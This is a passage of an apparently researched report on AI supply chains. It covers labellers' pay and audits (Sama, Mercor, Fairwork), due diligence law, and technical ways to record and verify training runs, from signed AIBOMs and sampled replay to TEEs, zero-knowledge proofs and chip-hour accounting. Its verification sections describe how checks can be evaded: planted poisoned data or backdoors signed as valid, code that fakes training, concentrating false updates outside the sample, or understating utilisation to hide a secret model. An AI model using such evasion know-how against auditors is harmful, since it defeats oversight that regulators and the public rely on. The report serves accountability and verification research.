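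Pay for labelling varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters' offers to civil rights lawyers, and Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more for other professionals. Sama, a labelling company with offices in Kenya and Uganda, set its lowest Kenyan salary in August 2025 at about $238 a month, which a lawyer on $400 an hour would earn in about 36 minutes.

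### Two payments

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to train a safety filter. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Quartz, the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11 to 16 per cent of that rate. The rest had to cover offices, managers, taxes and any profit.

Sama replied, in a statement quoted by BigDATAwire, that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage, and provided meals and counselling. For a 40-hour week, that comes to $1.21 to $1.86 an hour. So the two sides roughly agreed on the amount but disagreed about whether it was fair. Workers told *TIME* that productivity demands made the counselling hard to get. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

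Outsiders can calculate the workers' share in this case because journalists obtained both the contract and the payslips. In a more recent case, involving the Californian company Mercor, they have only the workers' side. Mercor supplies professionals to AI developers, with about 30,000 working through it each week. In November 2025 it told thousands of contractors that a project called Musen was ending, then offered them similar work on a project called Nova. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that the hourly rate fell from $21 to $16. One worker told Business Insider that they had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to.

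Mercor's chief executive had said two months earlier that its average rate was $95 an hour. Both figures could be right, since a few highly paid lawyers and doctors can raise an average substantially. But the workers' rates don't show whether the client was paying Mercor less or Mercor was keeping more.

### Why the trail is hard to follow

A worker may not know who the client is. 凤凰网's feature follows Katya, a writer who answered a recruitment firm's advertisement and ended up at Mercor. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client". She signed a contract, installed monitoring software and worked for two days before the project stopped. Mercor cancelled it a few days later. Katya is a pseudonym, used because she feared reprisals for talking about the work.

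Such secrecy is common. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) blames it on both technology companies and outsourcing firms, and says it limits accountability and research. The work can also move quickly. In March 2024 Scale AI's platform Remotasks abruptly cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, so an investigator who arrived a month later would have found only former workers.

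Suppose the developer of the invented model buys 200,000 graded answers that take 15 minutes each, or 50,000 hours of work. It pays its labelling firm $12 an hour, the firm pays its subcontractor $6, and the subcontractor pays its workers $100,000 in total, an average of $2 an hour. An auditor would need the accounts of all three companies to trace these payments, and the developer may have a right to see only its own. Even the full accounts might leave out unpaid time. If reading instructions and correcting rejected answers adds five unpaid minutes to each task, the real wage is $1.50 an hour.

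Some platforms do keep records detailed enough to reveal those five minutes. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about Outlier, a Scale AI platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers in Paris found that the resulting file can be turned into a video of the whole work session.

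*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejects the complaints and says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found that the company broke the law. Tracing is difficult because the platform holds evidence that the workers lack. A record of hours and payments would be enough to check wages without recording anyone's screen.

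### Fairwork's scores

The best-known independent check comes from Fairwork, which began as a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin Social Science Center. It scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Researchers read a company's policies, question its managers, and interview or survey its workers. A missing point means only that the researchers couldn't find enough evidence that the company met the standard.

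Fairwork (2025) rated 16 online work platforms and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Three platforms scored 8, but those best known for AI labelling did badly: Appen got 3, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1 and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0. About 31 per cent of the workers had gone unpaid for work at least once, and 40 per cent didn't know they could appeal against a platform's decisions. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, so these percentages may not hold for all platform workers.

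The top scores were higher than in the previous round, when Fairwork (2023) gave no platform more than 5, but the rise is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Two of the five platforms that scored 7 or 8 in 2025 were translation companies that Fairwork had just added to the table. Another, the Egyptian freelance platform Elharefa, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes, mostly to its terms of service. Fairwork acknowledges that someone still has to check whether the new terms help workers in practice.

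Sama's scores show how hard that check can be. It scored 0 at first in 2023, then 5 after it supplied more evidence and promised 24 changes. When Fairwork (2025) returned to the company, it couldn't confirm seven of the 24, and the score fell to 3. Fairwork had stopped giving points for promises, so the lower score doesn't mean that conditions had become worse. By then Sama had stopped using intrusive screen-monitoring software and had tied contracts more closely to the length of projects.

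Sama refused to let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff, so they found 32 current or recent workers through unions, other contacts and a public appeal. People with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. But some findings don't depend on the workers' accounts, including that Sama offered no permanent contracts and left dependants out of the food costs in its living-wage calculation.

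Fairwork has clearly changed companies' written policies, but there is much less evidence that it has changed pay. Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary by 2.3 per cent during the second assessment. It also rewrote its overtime policy after workers described unpaid meetings and corrections. Fairwork accepted the new policy as sufficient for the minimum-wage point, although a policy is not evidence that managers now pay for those hours.

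A score also puts no direct obligation on the supplier's clients. In February 2026, Sama workers told Swedish newspapers they had to watch intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama then gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy, as WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports. The timing doesn't prove that Meta was retaliating for the disclosures. But even a supplier with perfect employment policies would struggle to keep a thousand people employed after losing the client whose contract paid their wages.

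### Certifying the buyer

Fairwork now offers a certificate to the company that commissions the work, which has more control over prices and deadlines than its suppliers do. Each certificate covers one project. Assessors examine contracts and payroll, and contact workers anonymously. They stop the process if the company or a supplier obstructs them. The lower level, "Onboard", lasts 12 months and shows that the project has been assessed and that the company has accepted a binding plan to fix any problems. The higher level, "Endorsed", requires evidence that the company has fixed them.

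A customer could easily mistake "Onboard" for proof of good conditions. Fairwork also publishes its findings only if the company agrees. Certification typically takes six to 12 months, so it suits long-running contracts better than short bursts of work such as Katya's project, which stopped after she had worked on it for only two days. Fairwork's website presents Sama and another labelling company, Humans in the Loop, as case studies, but doesn't name any AI developer that holds a certificate.

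Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, takes a more voluntary approach. Its sourcing guidance asks developers to pay at least a local living wage, pilot tasks, write clear instructions and give workers a way to raise problems. Google DeepMind worked with the organisation to apply the guidance, and they published a case study in 2022.

Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights* adds that the OECD has included the guidelines in its due diligence guidance for AI. It also identifies a problem within developers, where several teams make decisions that affect labellers. For example, an engineering team may set a deadline without knowing that the purchasing team has agreed a price too low to cover the hours needed to meet it. Developers can adopt the guidelines without an outside check, so one that says it follows them has documented only a policy.

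### Factory audits and workers' own records

Other industries have long relied on social audits, in which an inspector visits a workplace, reads its records and interviews some of the staff. These audits have performed poorly. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University studied about 40,000 factory audits from 2011 to 2017 and found that almost half relied on false or unreliable information. In 2012 a fire at a clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the factory had received a well-known certificate for labour standards.

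One reason is that the factory or its customer often pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. The same reform might achieve less for social audits, because labour abuse is harder to measure than smoke, but it would remove an obvious conflict of interest.

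Audits may miss even more in labelling. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues point out in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (2024) that most methods for assessing human rights were designed for supply chains with a clear physical presence. An inspector can visit a factory but not the homes of 900,000 freelancers. General certificates are no substitute. Sama is a certified B Corporation, a label for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards, but Fairwork's first assessment gave it no points.

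Records from workers can fill some of these gaps. Payslips, screenshots and diaries can show unpaid hours that a payroll leaves out. On Mechanical Turk, workers use a browser tool called Turkopticon to rate the clients who post tasks. Unions also survey workers. Futurism cites 2025 research by the Communications Workers of America in which 22 per cent of American data workers said they had experienced homelessness. Such a survey reaches the people organisers can find, so it is better evidence that severe hardship exists than of how common it is.

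A hotline may get no calls because conditions are good or because workers are afraid to use it. Sama has channels for complaints and whistleblowing, but workers told Fairwork that they might lose their next contract if they complained. Sama has promised not to consider complaints when deciding whether to renew contracts.

The strongest evidence would come from comparing the two kinds of record. A union could collect payslips and time diaries from 100 workers, and an independent auditor could compare them with the company's payroll and the platform's activity logs. Workers could obtain some of those logs themselves, since data-protection laws in Europe and Kenya let people request the information a company holds about them. Testimony can also start an official investigation. In the smart-glasses case, Kenya's data-protection regulator opened one on its own initiative after the newspaper reports,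 according to HapaKenya (2026).

### Laws on services and laws on goods

Due diligence laws can apply to labelling because they cover services. The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive, adopted in 2024, applies to a company's suppliers of both goods and services. Lawmakers narrowed it in a deal reached in December 2025 and finalised in early 2026. It now covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with an EU turnover above €1.5 billion. Companies in both groups have until July 2029 to comply.

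The changes also removed the EU-wide right to sue for damages, leaving liability to national law. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies may focus on the parts of their supply chain where harm is most likely, which could include a labelling subcontractor in Nairobi. But a company that sees equally serious risks elsewhere may look at its direct suppliers first.

The French and German laws are already in force. France's 2017 law requires very large French companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing abuses, including at suppliers they have an established relationship with. Germany's law requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country to check their direct suppliers regularly, but indirect ones only if they have substantiated knowledge of a possible violation. A developer is less likely to have such knowledge if it never asks who its subcontractors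 are. In 2025 the German government proposed dropping the reporting duty and limiting fines to serious violations.

Forced-labour laws mostly cover goods. The American ban on imports from Xinjiang applies to "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise" made there "wholly or in part", as Widder and Wong quote it. If a company in Xinjiang used forced labour to label photographs and sent the labels to California over the internet, there would be no shipment to stop, because American customs rules don't treat electronic transmissions as goods subject to tariffs.

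A 2015 federal appeals court decision supports the same conclusion. Workers in Pakistan had made digital models of patients' teeth and sent them to Texas, where a company used them to print dental aligners. The court held that the "articles" covered by another part of the same tariff law were material things, and didn't include the digital models. The decision doesn't settle what the Xinjiang ban covers, but it weakens the argument that the ban covers a file of labels.

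From December 2027, the EU's forced-labour regulation will ban products made with forced labour at any stage. It applies to products, so a labelling contract or online access to a model probably falls outside it. A phone with a model installed is a product, and someone could argue that labelling was a stage in making it, but no authority has yet tested this argument.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Does it reach labelling bought as a service? |
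|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | Very large companies | Yes |
| French law | Very large French companies | Yes, where there is an established relationship |
| German law | Companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes, but with weaker duties for subcontractors |
| EU forced-labour regulation, from December 2027 | Products sold in the EU or exported from it | Probably not, unless the model is part of a product |
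| US Xinjiang ban | Imported goods | Probably not |

Extending the goods rules to data would not address most labellers' complaints. Forced labour means work that someone does involuntarily under threat of a penalty. Accepting $2 an hour because there is no better job does not by itself meet that definition. Minimum-wage and employment laws are more relevant, and which ones apply depends mainly on the country where the person works. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that former moderators could sue Meta there, although Sama had employed them. Kenya's parliament has since considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability.

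### What developers object to

Sama's wages exceeded the Kenyan minimum, but its 2025 salaries were below an independent estimate of a living wage. Developers and their suppliers argue that critics should compare wages with local pay. Workers answer that the minimum doesn't support a family, and several told Fairwork that they lived "hand to mouth" or borrowed money to get by. The living-wage estimate is the better comparison because it includes dependants.

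Developers can also argue that the supplier is the employer, as OpenAI said of its Kenyan subcontractor. This matters legally, but the developer still has influence. Tubaro observes that outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from the work without setting wages or supervising anyone, while competition among suppliers keeps pay low. A developer could write a minimum wage and a notice period into its contract, and require the supplier to impose the same terms on subcontractors.

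Confidentiality is a better objection, because a list of tasks could reveal what a developer is trying to improve, and labellers may see users' private material. But an auditor can check wages without reading the tasks. In the smart-glasses case, secrecy would also have kept users from learning that strangers were watching their recordings.

Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to raising pay for the lowest-paid work. If the invented developer raised the average wage for its 50,000 hours from $2 to $6, it would spend another $200,000. That is about 0.3 per cent of the cost of its training run, which is about $65 million at an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour. The increase would matter more to a developer that buys millions of hours of labelling, or to a small supplier whose client refused to pay more.

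## Recording a training run and checking the record

A training run combines chips, data and labelled answers, and normally takes place inside one company with no outsider present. The developer can make a record that ties the model to the data and hardware behind it, but has to do so during the run, because repeating the run produces different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which a company can in principle rebuild if it loses the build log.

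### Building the record step by step

Suppose the developer of the invented model wants a record that an auditor could check later. If the 20 trillion tokens of training data fill 100,000 files, the developer can start by hashing each file, then keep combining the hashes in pairs until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing one word in one file changes the final hash, and the developer can prove that a file belongs to the set by revealing about 17 other hashes, without showing the other files.

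The developer then hashes its training code, settings and software environment. The invented model starts from random weights, so the record needs the random seed, the number from which the software generates those weights. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would record the hash of that model instead. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adds the type of accelerator, the driver versions, the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and the finished model.

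Researchers already do some of this. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with the open model OLMo 2 in which researchers checked the hashes of all 64 data files before training. They also compared 24,081 chunks of text they had added with saved copies, and 20,000 chunks sampled from the remaining text with the official files. The run took five launches, four of which resumed from a saved state. A larger run may have many more restarts, and the developer has to record each one because it is an opportunity to change the data or the weights.

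With in-toto, an open-source framework, whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the filtering team's output hash differs from the training team's input hash, the files changed between the two steps. Sigstore provides tools for signing such statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for protecting the process that produces a piece of software.

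Finally, the developer lists everything in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which other companies' software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were created for inventories of ordinary software and now have fields for datasets and models. Few companies use them for AI. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software.

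### A platform that writes its own record

Most AIBOMs depend on the developer to fill them in honestly. AIBoMGen, a platform built by Vandendriessche's team at Ghent University, instead trains the model itself and writes the record during training. A user uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but can't run code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs, the logs and the finished model, notes the software environment, and signs the resulting AIBOM. Anyone with the platform's public key can check it.

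Producing the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Hashing would take longer for a frontier model but would still take little compute. At four bytes per token, the invented model's training data fills 80 terabytes. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte per second, 100 cores would finish in about 13 minutes.

The bigger obstacle is that users cannot run their own code. AIBoMGen handles only approved TensorFlow jobs that classify items or predict numbers from tables and images, whereas frontier developers write their own training software and change it often. Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on a computer with one consumer graphics card. They call it a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back a larger version. The signer would then be independent of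 the developer, but someone would have to approve every code change and run the platform on thousands of accelerators.

### What a valid signature leaves open

AIBoMGen also accepts poisoned data, training examples that someone planted to make the model misbehave. If the files are in the right format, the platform trains on them, hashes them and signs an accurate AIBOM.

Every signed record has the same weakness. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto "relocate" the problem of trust from the model to whoever signs for it. An intruder who controls the training cluster can plant a hidden behaviour in the model, and the cluster will sign the result as usual. Something similar happened to ordinary software in early 2026, when attackers got into the system that builds LiteLLM, a package used in AI applications, and released a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus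 use the case to show that a legitimate build system can put valid signatures on malicious software.

Like the engineer's false training log, a dishonest record can come from inside the developer. If the developer trained on pirated books kept in a folder called "licensed news", repeating the run would still match the record, because the developer did use those files. Only the publishers' licences and delivery records could show that the folder's name was false. The checks below can therefore test whether the developer trained the model as recorded, but not whether it had a right to the data.

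### Why repeating the run doesn't settle it

To repeat the invented model's training, an auditor would need the developer's private data and 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, at a cost of about $65 million. Even then the new weights would differ from the old ones, because computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

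Accelerators may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences grow over many thousands of updates. A mismatch between the two hashes therefore doesn't show that anyone cheated.

Engineers can remove these differences with extra work. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and passed the rounding decisions to the auditor. They got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, and the invented model has about 1,700 times as many. Google's TPUs make exact repetition easier. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure.

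### Repeating small parts of the run

Auditors can avoid most of the computation by repeating only a sample of the training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, introduced the basic method. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, and logs which data it used between checkpoints. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the logged updates and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The auditor can start from any checkpoint because each update depends only on the model's current state, the data and the settings.

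The auditor has to allow some distance between the two results because of rounding. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, the method therefore shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible. Someone cheating can try to hide a change within that distance, or join parts of two different runs.

The developer also mustn't know in advance which parts the auditor will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides each pass through the data into segments, hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the final hash. A public random number, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, selects the segments only after that hash is published. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, which saves a lot of space. If resuming the invented model's training takes 12 bytes per parameter,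 each checkpoint fills 2.4 terabytes. But the invented model may see most of its data only once, so its developer would need to publish hashes more often than once per pass.

Repeating 1 per cent of the invented model's training would take roughly 200,000 accelerator-hours and cost about $650,000. A developer or a well-funded regulator could afford that.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) improved the test for rounding differences. Its auditor compares gradients, which are the directions and sizes of the proposed changes to the weights, after measuring how much they vary between honest runs on different GPUs. None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the rule. The original proof-of-learning test let some of these attacks through even when it had a checkpoint for every update. OVIG added 14.3 per cent to the computation and, in the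 worst case observed, wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest work. If that rate applied to each of 300 sampled honest segments, about three would fail, so a failed check should lead to a second test before any penalty.

OVIG is designed for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune an open model. It relies on a committee with an honest majority to do the checking, and it doesn't keep the data private during a dispute. A frontier developer would probably refuse those terms.

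*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested sampled replay during the initial training of models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The software records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats about 1 per cent of the updates. It increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. This is the strongest recent result among methods that check the training process itself, although the invented model is still 100 times larger.

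Repeating a 1 per cent sample of the updates is likely to catch widespread cheating. If 300 updates are false, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 95 per cent, but if only ten are false, it is less than 10 per cent. Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through the run in their tests, and a developer who concentrated it in a few updates would be harder to catch. Their working version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computers, which they assume the developer can't copy or alter. That assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, but risky if the developer employs hundreds of skilled engineers and has a lot to hide.

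Another approach is to look for traces of the data in the checkpoints. Models predict text better for a short time after training on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses this to test whether each checkpoint predicts unusually well the data that the developer says came just before it. The developer must also commit to a random seed beforehand, so that it can't choose a convenient order for the data. The test takes little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, so it can find places where different runs were joined together that a small sample would miss. But Liu and Sharma found that it can't reliably detect extra, undeclared data. Fixing a random order in advance also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data during training.

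The training code needs checking too. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but copies finished weights hidden in the data. The program would give the same result every time an auditor reran it. They suggest requiring the code to have the normal structure of training, with separate parts for predicting, measuring the error and updating the weights.

### Chips that attest to their own work

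A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that is designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. When a program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key linked to the manufacturer. An auditor who has approved the program can check the signature to confirm that the approved version is running. If the program also hashes its data and results, the signed record covers those as well. With this setup, users could run their own code, which AIBoMGen doesn't allow.

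Confidential computing can add very little overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 server with and without the protection. With well-configured software, answering users' questions slowed by only 1 to 3 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. The slowdown depends partly on how much encrypted data the chips exchange. They exchange a great deal during training, so the low figure may not apply to a training run on 10,000 chips. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison puts the overhead of a commercial system that signs each stage of an AI pipeline at 10 per cent. Morrison works for EQTYLab, which sells the system.

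Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier versions of TEEs by measuring side effects of the computation, such as timing. The auditor also has to trust the company that designed the chip and holds the keys. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's signature on a statement about an American developer, but a Chinese inspector would have good reason to refuse it.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

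A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without showing the private numbers it used. The developer first commits to its data and weights by publishing something like a hash. It then turns the calculation into a long list of equations and produces a short proof that the committed numbers satisfy them. The auditor can check this proof without special hardware.

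Checking such a proof is fast, but producing it is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needed 882 seconds to prove one update of an image model with 10.1 million parameters, and 0.13 seconds to check the proof. The invented model has about 20,000 times as many parameters. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, one update would take about 200 days and a million updates would take more than half a million years. Developers could shorten this by dividing the work among many computers, and newer methods may be faster.

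*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system for this kind of fine-tuning, which publishes commitments to the dataset, starting model and settings along with the final proof.

Liang and colleagues prove a finished model's performance instead of its training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicted it. Adding up separate measurements of the main operations gave proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method could show that a model performs as claimed, but it provides no evidence of how the developer trained it or where the data came from.

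*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

| Check | Largest scale tested | Reported cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record from AIBoMGen | Small jobs on one graphics card | Under 0.4 seconds per job | Poisoned or wrongly labelled data |
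| Exact replay, by Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | A complete second run | Poisoned or wrongly labelled data |
| Sampled replay, by Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19 per cent more time | A few false updates outside the sample |
| TEE, by Asad and Grunseid | One B200 server | 1 to 3 per cent when answering questions | A flaw in the chip, or a dishonest chip maker |
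| Zero-knowledge proof of each update (Kaizen) | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per update | Poisoned or wrongly labelled data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per test | Any false claim about the training |

### Adding up the chip time

Even a perfect check of the declared run can't show whether the developer trained a second, secret model on the same chips. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the chip time that a site could supply with the time its declared jobs needed. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

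chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. The invented model needed 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If each accelerator has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and utilisation was 40 per cent, the run took 16.7 million chip-hours. The site could supply 21.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.9 million, or 23 per cent, would be enough to train a second model with about 59 billion parameters on the same text.

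But at a utilisation of 31 per cent, the declared run would have used all 21.6 million hours, leaving no gap. Both utilisation figures are believable. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent across all kinds of AI work, and that developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training. A developer with a secret model could therefore claim 31 per cent to hide the hours spent training it.

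An inspector can guard against this by assuming that every developer is efficient. At 50 per cent efficiency, the declared run accounts for only 13.3 million hours, so an honest developer that achieved 31 per cent would have to explain the other 8.3 million. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers improve their efficiency, which would also save them money. Between rival countries, however, this would mean giving technical help to a competitor.

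Better measurements would reduce false alarms. An inspector who repeats sampled segments on the same type of chip can also time them. If this showed that utilisation was between 38 and 42 per cent, the declared run must have taken between 15.9 and 17.5 million hours. Electricity meters on the servers could show how long the chips were idle, since idle chips use less power. Logs of failures and experiments could explain more of the gap, but an inspector would have to check those jobs too, because the developer might list an experiment that it never ran or add useless calculations to its code to make a job look larger.

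Power readings alone can't give the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies with the type of work, the temperature and the chip's speed. Developers often repeat some calculations during training because storing the first results would take too much memory. These repeats use power, but the rule of six doesn't count them.

The acceptable error depends on the rule the inspector is enforcing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. To hide a run of that size in a gap of 4.9 million hours, the developer would need 56 per cent utilisation, which would be hard to achieve. The same gap would be far too large for a treaty that banned undeclared runs above 10²⁴ operations.

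### A comparison with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks a plant to add its deliveries to its opening stock, subtract what it sent out, and compare the result with its closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because every measurement has error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kilograms. An error that size could hide the loss of 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb, so its inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

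Chip time is harder to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again if they doubt the first result, but an hour of chip time leaves nothing behind to measure. The number of useful operations in a chip-hour also depends on the skill of the developer's engineers, while the weight of plutonium doesn't depend on who handles it. The nuclear comparison works better for the chips themselves, which inspectors can count repeatedly, than for the computation they performed.

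The IAEA's methods for handling equipment are easier to copy. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the meters on site while the owner watches, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could open a random sample of the devices to check they don't secretly collect anything else.

### What the EU requires developers to document

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep up to date. The documentation includes the computational resources used for training, such as the number of operations, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. It also covers the design choices, the training methods, and how the provider obtained and selected the data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

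The AI Office and national authorities can see the documentation on request, and they must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of information, which doesn't have to include the compute or energy figures. The public has no right to either set, so a publisher or researcher can't do the calculation for the invented model unless the developer publishes the numbers.

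The rule on energy has another weakness. A provider that doesn't know how much energy the model consumed may estimate it from the computational resources. An official who then compared the two figures would find that they agreed, but only because the provider had calculated one from the other. A meter reading from the data centre or its electricity supplier would be an independent check.

The documentation is still useful. If the hypothetical developer reported that training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 90 days and 21.6 gigawatt-hours, the AI Office could ask how many chips it used and why they averaged only 31 per cent of their top speed. The Commission can also demand more documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

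### What a regulator can use and what rivals would need

Unlike a foreign inspector, a regulator can fine a company, question its staff and compare its records with those of its electricity supplier and cloud provider. It therefore doesn't need a check that would catch every possible form of cheating. The most practical combination at present would be a signed record made during the run, chip-hour totals, and a small number of randomly chosen segments that the developer repeats while inspectors watch. The developer would have to keep checkpoints to repeat those segments. No published test has tried this combination at frontier scale, so regulators should start with a trial. TEEs could reduce the work later, once someone has measured their overhead on large training runs.

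Sampled replay also exposes private data and code to the inspectors, which developers will resist. A regulator can deal with this fairly easily by working on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect the data better, but they are too slow to be worth requiring for a whole training run.

Confidentiality is much harder to protect in a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. Neither would hand its best model to the other's inspectors, so the inspectors would have to repeat the segments in a data centre that both sides trusted. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order". A government could also order its chip makers to build in a secret weakness, or its engineers to lie. Zero-knowledge proofs would be most valuable here, because they don't require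 either side to trust the other's hardware.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent types of check, including security features in chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and power meters. They expect that cheats could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and a treaty could require each side to send some of them regularly to a building the other side controls, where they could speak privately, though nobody knows how many would report their own government. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, if governments will allow them.

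A treaty would also have to cover every large site at once, because developers are getting better at dividing one training run among several data centres. Even with the more precise timing of sampled segments, inspectors couldn't rule out about 1.7 million chip-hours of undeclared use at each site the size of the invented developer's. Ten such sites could together hide the training of a second model as large as the declared one.

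## Whether the deployed model is the documented one

Even a perfect record of the invented model's training run ends with the hash of a weights file. A hospital that uses the model never sees that file. It sends a question over the internet and receives an answer that can also depend on how precisely the operator stores the weights, which filters it applies, and what it puts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each user's message.

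The hospital needs to know whether the system answering it is the one that somebody documented and tested. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the question formally. For any prompt x, a model gives each possible answer y some probability. The operator is serving the advertised model if

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

where P_spec describes the advertised model and P_actual the one that is running. An auditor can't try every prompt, so a test can show that the equation is false but can't prove that it is true. The equation also concerns behaviour, while a hash concerns files. The same file can behave differently under a new system prompt, and two different files can behave almost identically.

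### Four changes that can keep the same name

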